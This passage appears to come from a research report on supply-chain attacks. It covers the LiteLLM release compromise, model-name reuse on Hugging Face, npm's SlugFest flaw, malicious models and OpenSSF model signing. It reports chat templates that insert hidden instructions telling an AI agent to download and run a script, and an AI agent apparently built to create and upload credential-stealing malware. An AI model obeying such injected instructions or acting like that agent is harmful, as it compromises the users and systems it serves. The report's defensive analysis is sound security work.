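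Trusted publishing worked as designed but did not stop the attack either. PyPI confirmed that the registered workflow was publishing, but it does not check which code a workflow fetches and builds. After LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing, whoever could edit and run one GitHub workflow controlled the package's releases. This is an improvement over March, when a copied credential was enough to publish, but it makes the registry only as secure as the GitHub accounts behind the workflow.

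The immutable Docker tags protected existing versions, but the attacker left those alone and used a new tag, `v1.107.0`. The malicious images also went out under `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable`, which have to be movable because they follow new releases.

Nearly all these defences depended on the GitHub organisation. Branch protections and release approvals were settings there, and the workflow that PyPI trusted was a file there, so a single owner could change all of them. Requiring a third engineer's approval would have added little, because the owner could have removed that requirement too.

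### Who received the malicious version

Like the second malicious release in March, the package ran whenever any Python program started on the machine. This makes the infection awkward to remove, because `pip`, the usual tool for replacing a package, is itself a Python program and sets off the malware. Park (2026) explains in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, that the malware looked for passwords, cloud credentials and the logins of AI coding tools such as Claude and Codex. Where it could reach the gateway's database, it also copied the stored keys for every model provider. It sent the results to `litellm.dev`, a domain registered on 13 October that did not belong to LiteLLM, whose own address ends in `.ai`. On Linux and macOS it installed a backdoor, which fetched a server address from GitHub every hour and ran whatever code that server supplied.

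*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites figures from the security company Wiz that put downloads of version 1.107.0 at about 49,000. The count includes mirrors and automated build caches, as Park notes, so it overstates the number of infected machines. It also leaves out the container images, which stayed available on Docker Hub longer than the package did on PyPI.

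A smaller share of installations seems to have picked up the malware than in March, when the estimate was around 46%. The malicious package was on PyPI for 103 minutes. At the March rate of about 1,700 downloads a minute, users would have downloaded LiteLLM about 175,000 times in that window, and the 49,000 malicious downloads Wiz counted would be 28% of the total. At the November and early December rate of about 2,640 a minute, they would be 18%. More users may have pinned their versions or adopted cooldowns after the first attack. The comparison is rough because the March count of malicious downloads came from PyPI and the October count came from Wiz.

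Within about four and a half hours of the upload, somebody was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models each account could use. Wiz identified this as LLMjacking, a known crime in which thieves run AI models on other people's accounts at the account holders' expense. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the malicious release.

### Applying the acceptance rule

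Suppose a company installed the package from PyPI on the morning of 21 October and checked everything the acceptance rule requires. Its policy $P$ allows LiteLLM's release workflow to publish `litellm`.

1. **$H(f)=d$ holds.** The pipeline computed the digest from the finished file, with the malware already inside, and nobody altered the file afterwards.
2. **$\text{Verify}(k_c,s,d)$ holds.** The pipeline's own signing step produced the signature.
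3. **$\text{id}(c)=i$ holds.** The certificate names LiteLLM's release workflow, and that workflow did build the file.
4. **$(i,n)\in P$ holds.** LiteLLM had registered this workflow with PyPI as the publisher of `litellm`.

The company accepts the file, assuming the package carried an attestation with a Sigstore certificate. If it didn't, a company that required such attestations would have refused the package, but would also have had to refuse every other release that lacked one.

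The malicious container images also passed their signature check, which was simpler because it used no certificate. Users verified the signature with a public key stored in LiteLLM's repository. Dholakia had advised them to fetch that key by commit hash so that no one could swap it. The advice was sound, but it could not stop this attack, because the pipeline signed the malicious images with the matching private key.

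### What the attestation recorded, and whether checking the source would have helped

Cornelißen reports that the signature and origin of 1.107.0 looked correct, but does not reproduce an attestation. A Sigstore certificate names the repository in which the workflow runs. LiteLLM runs its release workflow in the separate release repository, which fetches the gateway's code from elsewhere. An attestation for 1.107.0 would therefore probably have correctly named the release repository and not mentioned the lookalike.

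Checking the source repository in the certificate would not have helped a user distinguish the malicious version from legitimate releases. A policy that named the release repository accepted the malicious version. A policy that named `BerriAI/litellm`, where the real code is, rejected it along with every legitimate release, because those also come from the release repository. Separating the repositories was meant to protect the release credentials, but it also reduced what users could learn about the code from the certificate.

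Other checks would have done better. The table compares how several policies would have treated the malicious version and an ordinary release.

| What the user requires | Version 1.107.0 | An honest release |
|---|---|---|
| A valid certificate for the release workflow | Accept | Accept |
| A certificate that names `BerriAI/litellm` | Reject | Reject |
| Signed provenance showing that the build fetched its code from `BerriAI/litellm` | Reject | Accept |
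| Source files identical to the public repository | Reject | Reject |
| A release at least one day old | Reject | Accept after a day |

Signed provenance that listed the fetched code would have immediately distinguished the malicious release from the legitimate ones. In the spring, Dholakia had listed SLSA provenance among LiteLLM's next steps. But it would have helped only if it recorded every repository the build used and the attacker could not change how the pipeline generated it. An owner who can rewrite the workflow can also rewrite a step that records what it did. SLSA Level 3 is designed to prevent this kind of forgery by keeping the signing secret away from the project's own build steps.

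Source files can be compared with a project's public code without any attestation. PyPI distributes a source archive alongside the ready-to-install packages. After the attack, Singh, who works at the security company SafeDep, compared each file in the archive with LiteLLM's public code (*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, 2026). The archive did not match the code under the `v1.107.0` tag. It was closest to a later version of the main branch, but five files differed.

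Four of the five differences were harmless. Each added a line naming the project's README file, and the legitimate releases that Singh examined contained the same edits. The fifth file had one extra line, `data = "cook"`, which made the build tool copy a folder called `cook` into the finished package. That folder contained the malware and was missing from the source archive. A person who knew which edits were normal could have spotted the extra line in minutes. An automatic comparison that required identical files would have flagged legitimate releases too, and users tend to turn off checks that raise false alarms.

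The attacker could have avoided the mismatch by adding the malware to the official repository, which the owner's token allowed. Checks of the source would then have found nothing wrong, but the malicious code would have been visible in a public project that many developers and security companies watch. A reliable source check therefore makes such an attack riskier but does not rule it out.

The October attack is close to what the convergence claim predicts. The file had a valid signature and nobody altered it after signing, but whoever published it should not have been able to. Someone who sees these as two disciplines could answer that the failures were all in access control, since LiteLLM left a key active and gave the agent platform an owner's token, while the integrity checks correctly reported which pipeline had built the file. I find this answer only half convincing, because better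 provenance could have exposed the lookalike repository even with the accounts stolen.

Integrity checks depend on account security more than the reverse, though. An attacker with an owner's account can defeat many of these checks, and even a perfect one cannot show whether the person using an owner's token is the owner or a thief.

### What LiteLLM changed afterwards

LiteLLM first locked its public registries and removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account, which it was confident the attacker had not touched and temporarily made an owner. Jensen and Wang write that the company then assumed all its credentials had been stolen and began revoking them, including those for outside services. This dealt with the immediate cause, since it would have disabled the master key and any other forgotten key. But to prevent the next leaked key from staying active, someone has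 to confirm after each leak that the old key no longer works.

On 23 October LiteLLM replaced the key that signed its container images. The attacker had access to the company's build secrets for eleven days and may have copied the key. With a copy, the attacker could have kept signing images without using LiteLLM's pipeline.

Keyless signing removed that possibility. The pipeline has signed images with Sigstore's short-lived certificates since version 1.111.0-dev.3, which LiteLLM announced on 15 November. The new verification command, reproduced in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026), accepts an image only if the certificate names the file `release.yml` on the main branch of `BerriAI/project-releaser`.

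That appears to be the repository the attacker altered in October. If so, the malicious images would probably also have passed the new check, because the genuine workflow would have obtained a valid certificate for them. Keyless signing protects against stolen signing keys, but the October attacker did not need to steal one.

The change would still help somewhat against a similar attack. Because the command names the main branch, it would reject an image built from a temporary branch like the ones the attacker used on 10 October. An intruder would have to change the protected branch and risk being noticed. The attacker deleted the pipeline's own records 14 minutes after the release, but Sigstore's public log would keep a record of the signing that not even LiteLLM could quietly delete.

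Two other measures, the private registry and a code review, address different problems. In the review, the security company Trail of Bits worked with OpenAI to look for vulnerabilities in LiteLLM's code and propose patches. Both measures should make the gateway safer to run, but the October attacker did not exploit a flaw in the gateway's code.

The causes that mattered most were the unrevoked key, the powers of the token behind it, and a single owner's ability to override every other control. If the token could only have proposed changes, the attacker would still have faced the approval rules that blocked the first attempt. The override is harder to give up because LiteLLM used the same kind of power to expel every account from its organisation within hours, and a company that has locked itself out of its own repositories needs somebody who can get back in. A company can keep that emergency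 power and still protect its releases by requiring final approval outside GitHub, for example at the registry. An intruder who controls the GitHub organisation would then have to break into a second system before anything reaches users.

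## Reused names and impostor models on npm and Hugging Face

In the October attack, LiteLLM's altered pipeline fetched its code from an account whose name differed from the real one by a single hyphen. The attacker had to break into LiteLLM before the lookalike account was useful. Attackers often don't need to break in, because developers and their programs choose models and packages by name. A platform may later assign an account's name to somebody else, and anyone can register a similar one.

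### Deleted and transferred names on Hugging Face

A program can download a model from Hugging Face with one line of code containing the model's two-part name, `author/model`. Only one account can hold an author name at a time, so at any given moment the name points to one publisher. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when an organisation deleted its account, anyone could register the name again and upload a model under the old model's name.

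How soon anyone notices depends on how the publisher left. If an organisation deletes its account, its models disappear and programs that request them get an error. If it first transfers the models to another account, for example after a merger, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, even after the old account is deleted. If a stranger then registers the old name and creates a model with the same name there, the redirect stops, and programs start receiving the stranger's model instead of the genuine one without any error in between.

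Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services whose catalogues offer Hugging Face models for deployment. Both catalogues still listed models whose authors had deleted their accounts. On each service, the researchers registered an abandoned name, uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own servers, and deployed it through the catalogue. This gave them access to the environment running the model. On Vertex AI, this was a container with limited reach. On Azure, they obtained the endpoint's permissions, which an attacker could use as an entry point into a customer's cloud environment.

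Google learned of the problem in February 2025. It now scans its catalogue daily and blocks the deployment of any model whose author has disappeared. If the scan checks only whether the author's name exists, it would miss a stranger who registers the name between two scans. The scan also doesn't protect people who download directly from Hugging Face. Saraf and Balassiano found thousands of open-source projects on GitHub that refer to names anyone could claim. Some of the references were in default settings and example notebooks, which a review of dependencies might miss.

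### Fetching by name and by fixed revision

Hugging Face stores each model as a Git repository, which keeps the old versions and identifies each one by a commit hash. A program can ask for whatever is current under a name, or for one particular version:

```python
from_pretrained("SaltmarshAI/wavecast")
from_pretrained("SaltmarshAI/wavecast", revision="<full commit hash>")
```

Suppose the shipping company from the earlier example uses this hypothetical model to forecast wave heights. It chose the January version and recorded its hash.

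| Month | What happens on Hugging Face | Fetching by name | Fetching the January revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | The lab publishes the model | January version | January version |
| February | The lab publishes an improved version | February version | January version |
| March | The lab transfers the model to a new account and deletes the old one | February version, through the redirect | January version, through the redirect |
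| April | A stranger registers `SaltmarshAI` and uploads another `wavecast` | The stranger's model | An error |

The error in April is the safe outcome, since the stranger has no practical way to give different files the same hash. If the stranger copied the lab's whole repository and added a malicious version on top, the January hash would still identify the lab's original files, and the company would safely download those from the stranger's copy.

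The `revision` setting also accepts a branch or tag name, which gives no more protection than trivy-action's tags did in March. Some models also load code from a second repository, which needs its own fixed revision. For production systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning the model and then keeping a private copy. With a private copy, the company also avoids the error in April.

Here an integrity check makes up for a failure of identity, which fits the view that the two are separate disciplines. But the fixed revision only protects a choice the company has already made. When the company wants the February improvements, it has to decide whether to accept a new hash, and to do that it needs to know who published the new version.

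### SlugFest, the same mistake in npm's trusted publishing

A registry has to identify the publisher to decide who may upload. It cannot rely on a fixed revision, because each release has a new digest. Under trusted publishing, npm identifies a pipeline by the token that GitHub issues to it. The token contains the repository's name, in the form `owner/repository`, and permanent numeric IDs for the repository and its owner. These IDs stay the same when somebody renames or transfers the repository. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that npm recorded the name and did not check the IDs.

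Researchers at Bloom Security named the flaw SlugFest, after "slug", GitHub's word for the `owner/repository` string. If a maintainer registered a repository with npm and later renamed, transferred or deleted it, the slug could become available. Because npm identified the repository by its slug, a stranger could then create a repository with the same slug, add a workflow file with the expected filename, and receive permission to publish the maintainer's package.

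Bloom carried out the whole attack on a package of its own. The resulting release also had a valid attestation, which named the attacker's repository. That repository had taken over the registered slug, so a user who compared the attestation with the expected name would have found a match. All four conditions of the acceptance rule hold, and the policy $P$ contains the right string, but the string now refers to a different party than it did when the maintainer wrote it down.

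The flaw affected only packages that had never been published from their registered repository, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). These would include projects whose maintainers set up trusted publishing but kept uploading by older methods. GitHub also prevents anyone else from claiming a repository's slug if the repository had more than 100 clones in the week before its owner's account was renamed or deleted. Myers says that Bloom accounted for this by counting only slugs that a stranger could claim.

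Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. They averaged roughly 700 each, so most were probably obscure. A single one could still do damage, because npm packages can include a script that runs automatically on installation. Myers said it was unknown whether anyone had exploited the flaw.

Bloom argues that AI coding agents make such flaws more dangerous because the agents install packages without a person reviewing each one. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports Bloom's estimate that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical machine and close to 350 on a developer's. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the article's other figure of two to three direct installations a day on developers' machines, or 60 to 90 a month. Bloom also reports blocking a customer's agent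 from installing one of the exposed packages, so the company has a commercial interest in the argument.

Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June 2026, and GitHub, which owns npm, confirmed it three days later. GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. A trusted-publishing configuration now expires unless the pipeline publishes a release within 48 hours, and the first release ties the configuration to the repository's permanent identity. An unused configuration is therefore open to takeover for at most two days instead of indefinitely. Zorz notes that GitHub has not said whether it applied the permanent identity retroactively to configurations that had already published. Myers's account suggests that npm was already checking the numbers in those cases.

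GitHub's *Repo-jacking explained* (2024) describes an earlier case of the same mistake. In May 2022, a researcher took over the abandoned repository name `hautelook/phpass`. Packagist, the main PHP registry, automatically collected new releases from GitHub, so the researcher could publish malware there without access to the maintainer's Packagist account. Packagist has since closed that route, but trusted publishing opened a similar one on npm in July 2025 by again letting a GitHub name determine what a registry would publish.

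### Permanent numbers in place of names

Hugging Face users and npm made the same error. They recorded a name to identify whoever held it at the time, but later checks only compared the text of the name. Recording an identifier that the platform never reassigns prevents this. Boost Security's *Sleeper Squats* explains that PyPI already did so. When deciding whether to accept a release, it checks the repository owner's permanent number in GitHub's token and ignores the name.

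Many other services cannot easily follow PyPI, because their rules check only one string, the token's "subject". Amazon's cloud works this way when it decides whether a GitHub pipeline may use a customer's account. GitHub therefore began putting the permanent numbers into that string in April 2026. A repository called `octocat/my-repo` could switch to the subject `repo:octocat-123456/my-repo-456789`, where 123456 is the owner's permanent number and 456789 is the repository's.

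The hyphen made this format unsafe because GitHub allows hyphens and digits in names. A stranger could register an organisation called `octocat-123456` and create a repository in it called `my-repo-456789`. Under the old format, which existing organisations still used, the stranger's subject would be identical to the real project's new one. The stranger could then wait for the real project to adopt the new format and update its cloud permissions to match.

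Name reuse had threatened only projects that had given up a name, but this flaw exposed active ones, including the largest. Boost Security's researcher confirmed that a second test account could produce the string that GitHub's own settings page listed as the one for a test project to trust. Someone else had already registered `aws-2232217`. GitHub withdrew the feature after about a day, and Boost Security knows of no victims. GitHub's later version joins the name and number with `@`, which cannot appear in an organisation's or repository's name. It applies automatically to repositories created after 15 July 2026, but older ones have to opt in.

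A permanent number shows that an account or repository is the same one as before, but different people may now control it. A repository keeps its number when its owner transfers it, so a service that checks only that number will keep trusting the repository under its new owner. An intruder with a stolen login also acts under the genuine numbers, as LiteLLM's attacker did in October.

### Impostors who need no abandoned name

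An impostor can also open a new, plausible-looking account instead of finding an abandoned name. In May 2026, a Hugging Face model disguised as an OpenAI release had a reported 244,000 downloads. As with LiteLLM, the download count was probably much higher than the number of people affected. A high count can also mislead later visitors into thinking that others have checked the model.

Permanent ID numbers do not help against impostors, because the platform delivers exactly the repository the user asked for, and the user is wrong about who runs it. The company's policy either lists the wrong publisher or does not exist. Pinning a revision can make matters worse, because it preserves the impostor's files as the approved version.

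On 24 November 2026 a new account published a model called `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, named after Meta's Llama family. The security company JFrog found that the upload contained a program that steals credentials and no real weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's conclusion that an AI agent designed to attack systems had built and uploaded it. The agent tested the model on its own machine 14 seconds after the upload, and the malware sent the agent's API key and database password to a public page on Hugging Face.

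Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second fake, `mistral-7b-utterance`. The account's unchanged permanent ID links the two models. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The person directing the agent has not been identified.

### How a model download can carry code or instructions

A model download can contain executable code. Weights are only numbers, which a program can read without executing anything, but a download usually includes more than weights, and some weight formats can store more than numbers.

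The oldest risk is pickle, Python's general format for saving objects to a file. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects. These instructions can call arbitrary functions, so opening a malicious file can run the attacker's code. Since version 2.6, PyTorch, the library that most often reads such files, by default executes only what ordinary weights require. The safetensors format avoids this problem because it stores only numbers and a description of their layout. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) adds that the safetensors loader rejects a file with any bytes that the layout does not account for.

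A model can also come with Python files that define a custom architecture. Its configuration file points to them, and the `transformers` library runs them if the user has set `trust_remote_code=True`. This happens before the library reads any weights, so the code runs whatever format the weights are in, and even if there are none, as in the second JFrog model.

A subtler attack uses the chat template, a small program that runs before every reply and assembles the conversation into the single text the model reads. A malicious template can try to run commands on the computer. `transformers` and many other programs prevent this by executing templates in a restricted environment, but some inference servers don't. A restricted template can still add instructions to the prompt, because adding text is its normal function, and the user never sees them in the chat window.

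GGUF, the usual format for running models on personal computers, stores the template in the same file as the weights. An attacker can also append a complete program to the end of the file, and the model will load and answer as before. This works because the start of the file lists where each block of weights is, and programs such as llama.cpp read those blocks and ignore whatever follows them.

| Place in the download | When it can do harm | Protection |
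|---|---|---|
| Pickle file | When a program loads it | Safetensors, or PyTorch 2.6 or later with its default setting |
| Accompanying Python files | On loading, if the user allows remote code | Leave the setting off, or read the files and fix the revision |
| Chat template | At every message | Supply a template that somebody has reviewed |
| Extra bytes at the end of a GGUF file | When another command extracts and runs them | Compare the file's length with its stated contents |

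### The November scan of Hugging Face

On 26 November 2026 the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for poisoned chat templates and for programs hidden at the end of GGUF files. It found five malicious repositories, from two accounts. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the project examined 572,184 templates, reading their code without running it. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files. About one in 45,000 of those was malicious.

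An account called `timdedid` published three of the models. When a user's message contained "What is", the template added a false system instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script. The attack could succeed only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Malspark could not obtain the script, so what it did is unknown.

The other account, `Mir2k`, published two models with a Windows program hidden after the weights. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam. The template instructed the model to begin every answer with a command, and a user who copied and ran that command would extract and start the hidden program. `Mir2k` uploaded the files with harmless templates on 22 and 24 November and replaced those templates with the malicious ones on 26 November. A user who had pinned the revision before then would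 have kept the harmless template, but the file would still have contained the hidden program.

The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. Malspark's headline describes these as "2400+ victims", but Düzgün acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The number of infections is unknown. `Mir2k`'s two models account for 1,946 of the downloads, and everyone who downloaded them before 26 November received no trigger.

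Five is also a minimum for malicious models on the site, because the scan checked only certain hiding places on a single day. Researchers showed in 2021 that malware can be hidden in the least significant digits of a model's weights, where a check of templates and trailing bytes would not find it. Such a check would also miss a model trained to misbehave. A template that quietly recommended one company's products would be hard to distinguish from a legitimate one. The results also exclude JFrog's fake Llama, because Hugging Face had removed it two days before the scan.

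The scan did not cover copies elsewhere. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that one of the `timdedid` files was still available on 29 November from Ollama, another service for downloading models, where it had 173 downloads. The copy had a different name but the same digest as the malicious file.

### Hugging Face's own checks

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but its automatic scanning had not stopped them. KIberblick reports that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, the platform scans only files smaller than 2 gigabytes. One of the `Mir2k` models has nine billion parameters, and its weights take up about 4.5 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter, a common level of compression. The other `Mir2k` file might have passed even without this limit, because the attacker had compressed the hidden program, which removed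 the patterns that antivirus software recognises. The second JFrog model also drew no warning, because it contained no pickle file for a scanner to flag.

Raising the size limit would catch uncompressed programs, and checking GGUF files for bytes after the weights would catch the compressed ones too. Judging templates is harder, because ordinary templates can also contain instructions to the model.

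Saraf and Balassiano reported their findings on name reuse to Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but wrote in September 2025 that the risk remained. Hugging Face could retire all abandoned names permanently, or retire only the popular ones, as GitHub does. Permanent retirement would prevent a returning organisation from recovering its own name unless Hugging Face made exceptions, and for those it would need proof of who was asking.

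Hugging Face also marks some organisations as verified. The mark can help a person who visits the page of a supposed OpenAI model, but it doesn't help when a script fetches the model by name without loading the page. KIberblick recommends following the link to the model from the developer's official website, which avoids judging a search result by its name.

That advice does not work for modified models, which the original developer did not publish. All five malicious models in the November scan were advertised as "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning somebody had removed the model's safety training. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counts more than 6,500 models with such labels on the site in July. A rule that accepted only the original developer's account would have blocked the five malicious models along with thousands of others. A user who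 wants a modified model has to judge the person who modified it, using evidence such as the account's age and whether the person explains how they made the file. `Mir2k`'s account was new, and 12 of its 14 repositories were empty pages named after models that people expected other developers to release.

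## Signing model weights with the OpenSSF tool

A user who trusts a publisher still has to check that a download came from that publisher. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, provides a tool for this called `model-signing`. It released version 1.0 on 4 April 2025, after a year of work by engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) explains that the team that trains a model is usually not the team that deploys it, and that nothing on a model hub shows whether an upload matches what the training produced. In June 2025 the OpenSSF published the signature format as a specification, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), so that other programs can create and check compatible signatures.

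### One signature for many files

A large model is a folder containing the weights, a configuration file, a tokenizer that cuts text into the units the model reads, and often a chat template. The weights alone can fill several files, since Hugging Face recommends splitting them into files of about 20 gigabytes and refuses any file over 50, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025).

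If a publisher computed one digest over the whole folder, correcting a line in the configuration file would mean hashing hundreds of gigabytes again. Users would also have to download every file to verify any of them, even though some hubs offer the same weights in both safetensors and pickle formats and most users want only one.

Signing each file separately avoids this but lets someone mix files from different releases. They could combine the January weights with the February configuration, and every file would have a valid signature even though the publisher never released that combination.

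OMS instead uses one signature over a list of digests:

1. The signing program computes a digest for each file in the folder. It can hash several files at once, and can split very large files into portions.
2. It writes the file paths and digests into an in-toto statement, the format that attestations use.
3. It signs the statement and puts the statement and signature together in an envelope.
4. It adds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a certificate and the record of a log entry, and saves everything as one file, normally `model.sig`.

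The result is called a Sigstore bundle even if the signer used an ordinary key. Because the bundle is a separate file, signing does not alter the model and works with any weight format.

The signature protects only the files on the list. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and metadata that works when the publisher has signed only the weights. Signing the whole release prevents the attack, but the paper reports that publishers on open hubs rarely do this. `model-signing` covers the whole folder by default, apart from Git's own files, so verification would fail if someone changed a chat template after signing.

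### What the verifier must already know

The tool supports three ways of connecting a signature to a publisher.

| Method | What the signer uses | What the verifier must know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Sigstore identity | A login, or a pipeline's workload identity | The signer's address or workflow, and the login provider that confirms it |
| Certificate | A private key and a certificate for it | The root certificate of the authority that vouches for the signer |
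| Plain key pair | A private key | The matching public key |

With a plain key pair, the verifier must get the public key from a trustworthy source and keep track of whether the publisher has replaced it. A certificate lets the publisher replace its signing key without telling every user, because the certificate authority can certify the new one. However, the verification command in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) specifies a root certificate but not a particular signer. A company that used a root shared by many organisations could therefore accept signatures from any of them, so the method is safest when the root belongs to the publisher.

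The project recommends Sigstore as the default for signing but sets no default for verification. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) explains that no sensible default exists, because the software cannot determine whom a user trusts. The user therefore has to supply the policy $P$ from the acceptance rule, at least for the model being verified.

### Signing and checking a model

Suppose the lab behind the hypothetical `wavecast` model had signed its January release. Its release engineer would run one command:

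```
model_signing sign wavecast
```

A browser window opens and she logs in through Google as `release@saltmarsh.example`. The tool obtains a short-lived certificate for that address and writes `model.sig`. The lab uploads the signature with the model, and its website states which address and login provider it uses for signing. The shipping company downloads both and runs:

```
model_signing verify wavecast \
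  --signature model.sig \
  --identity release@saltmarsh.example \
  --identity_provider https://accounts.google.com
```

The tool checks the signature and compares the address and provider in the certificate with the ones the company typed. It then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the signed list. If everything matches, it prints "Verification succeeded".

The company has to specify the provider because an email address alone does not show who confirmed it. Two login services could each issue a token for the same address, and one of them might not have checked that the user owned it. IBM publishes the identity and provider for its Granite models in *Signature verification*. The identity is `Granite.Preview@ibm.com`, and the provider is a login service that IBM runs.

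In a demonstration, Red Hat signed a copy of a Granite model, verified it, deleted `config.json` and ran the check again. The tool printed "Verification failed with error: Signature mismatch". The wording is slightly misleading, because the signature was still genuine but the folder no longer matched the signed list. Editing or adding a file also makes verification fail.

If a stranger alters `config.json` and signs the whole folder again, the company's command fails because the certificate contains the stranger's address, as with the re-signed copy of `tidecalc`. The command would succeed if the company had copied the address from the stranger's download page. An impostor on Hugging Face could publish a signed model with complete verification instructions, and every step would work. The company therefore has to get the expected identity from a source the impostor does not control, such as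 the lab's website.

Even if the lab's account is secure, someone who controlled only the storage could replace the current model with an older one that the lab had signed, perhaps one with a known defect. The older model would still pass a check of the signer's identity. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, proposes that verifiers also require the signed statement to include a particular model name and, where possible, a version.

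### Who signs models

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. Signed models have a badge on their pages, and users check them with NVIDIA's certificate. In the procedure in NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, users download that certificate from the NGC service itself. An intruder who controlled the service could replace the model, signature and certificate together, so a careful user would keep the certificate from an earlier download or compare it with a copy from elsewhere. The article's example is Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature on it shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but not that it matches Meta's original.

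Red Hat includes model signing in version 1.3 of its Trusted Artifact Signer. The product also has a component that checks signatures before a model starts on OpenShift, Red Hat's platform for running containers. OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) lists IBM and the AI company Cohere as further adopters. IBM still calls its signatures experimental, and version 1.1.1 of the tool is labelled alpha on PyPI.

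Google also built a prototype for Kaggle, its hub for models and datasets. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) explains that the hub signs each model an author uploads, using the author's hub account as the identity. This requires no extra work from authors, but the signature cannot reveal changes made between training and upload.

Hugging Face would benefit most from a similar system because it hosts impostors. The signing method it documents in *Signing commits with GPG* applies to changes in a repository. Publishers can upload an OMS signature as an additional file, and users can check it themselves. In early 2026 the OpenSSF still listed integration with more hubs as future work.

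Past experience suggests that hubs will largely determine how many models are signed. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which covered Hugging Face, PyPI, Maven and Docker Hub, found that making signatures mandatory increased the number of signatures and that dedicated tools improved their quality. Ruoti and colleagues (2026) examined 16.1 million code changes by 71,694 developers on GitHub and found that the platform had automatically added the signatures on most of the signed changes.

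### Whether anyone checks

There seems to be no public figure for how often users verify the models they download. One would be hard to collect, because the check runs on the user's machine, where neither the publisher nor the hub can observe it. Kliukovkin writes that producers have begun to sign models, but that checking the signatures at deployment is still manual. A signature that nobody checks doesn't stop an attack, although it can help investigators afterwards.

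Supporters of signing reply that software should do the checking. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends that hubs verify signatures between upload and download, and that users check them again just before loading the model. Kliukovkin has proposed adding the check to the component that downloads weights in KServe, a widely used system for running models on clusters of servers. The model would not start if the signature were missing or the check crashed. This strictness is necessary because an attacker who can replace a model in storage can also delete its signature.

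Hashing a model adds less time when it happens during the download than afterwards. Kliukovkin downloaded a 140-gigabyte file, about the size of a 70-billion-parameter model, in 37 minutes. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to that time, while hashing it afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the computer had to read the whole file from disk again.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that ordinary processors are too slow to hash very large models at every stage of their use, and proposes hashing on the graphics chips that run them. This is compatible with Kliukovkin's position, because Kliukovkin's download ran at only about 63 megabytes a second, and a single processor core can easily hash data at that rate. On much faster storage, hashing could become the slowest step.

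### CoSAI's three levels

CoSAI's guidance, which the group's governing board approved in September 2025, treats a signed file list as the first step in a longer plan. It distinguishes three kinds of claim that a producer can sign. Integrity claims give a model's digest, provenance claims describe how the producer made it, and property claims cover anything else, such as a test score. The guidance also sets out three levels of maturity, illustrated here with `wavecast`.

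| Level | What the producer signs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic artifact integrity | The model's files | The lab released exactly these files |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | Links to the models and other parts it depends on | The lab made `wavecast` by fine-tuning a particular signed model |
| 3. Structured attestations, provenance and policy | Detailed claims about training, evaluation and compliance | The lab trained it on a named set of buoy records and measured its error on a named test |

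At the third level, a company can write rules for software to enforce, such as rejecting any model without a signed test result from an approved evaluator. The evaluator does not have to be the model's producer, because other parties can sign separate claims about the same model.

Like any attestation, a signed test score can be false. CoSAI says users should first decide whether they trust the party making a claim, and should trust it less if a claim turns out to be false. The identity behind a signature therefore matters more at each level. A user relies on the lab for a bare file list only to say which files it released, and can check those files directly, but usually cannot check a claim about training data and has to depend on the lab's honesty. This supports the claim that supply chain security is converging with identity and trust, although it also means that users will lower their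 trust in a dishonest lab only after somebody discovers the lie.

The tool is still at the first level. Its format has room for further claims, and the project intends to add information from model cards, the documents in which producers describe their models. The claims could take up more files than the model does, so the developers have proposed storing them all in one file, with one claim per line. *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, by the GitHub user ralphbean, describes how each claim would refer to the model by a root hash, a single digest computed from the whole file list. It would then be clear that claims made by different parties years apart concern the same model.

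### Fine-tuned and quantized copies

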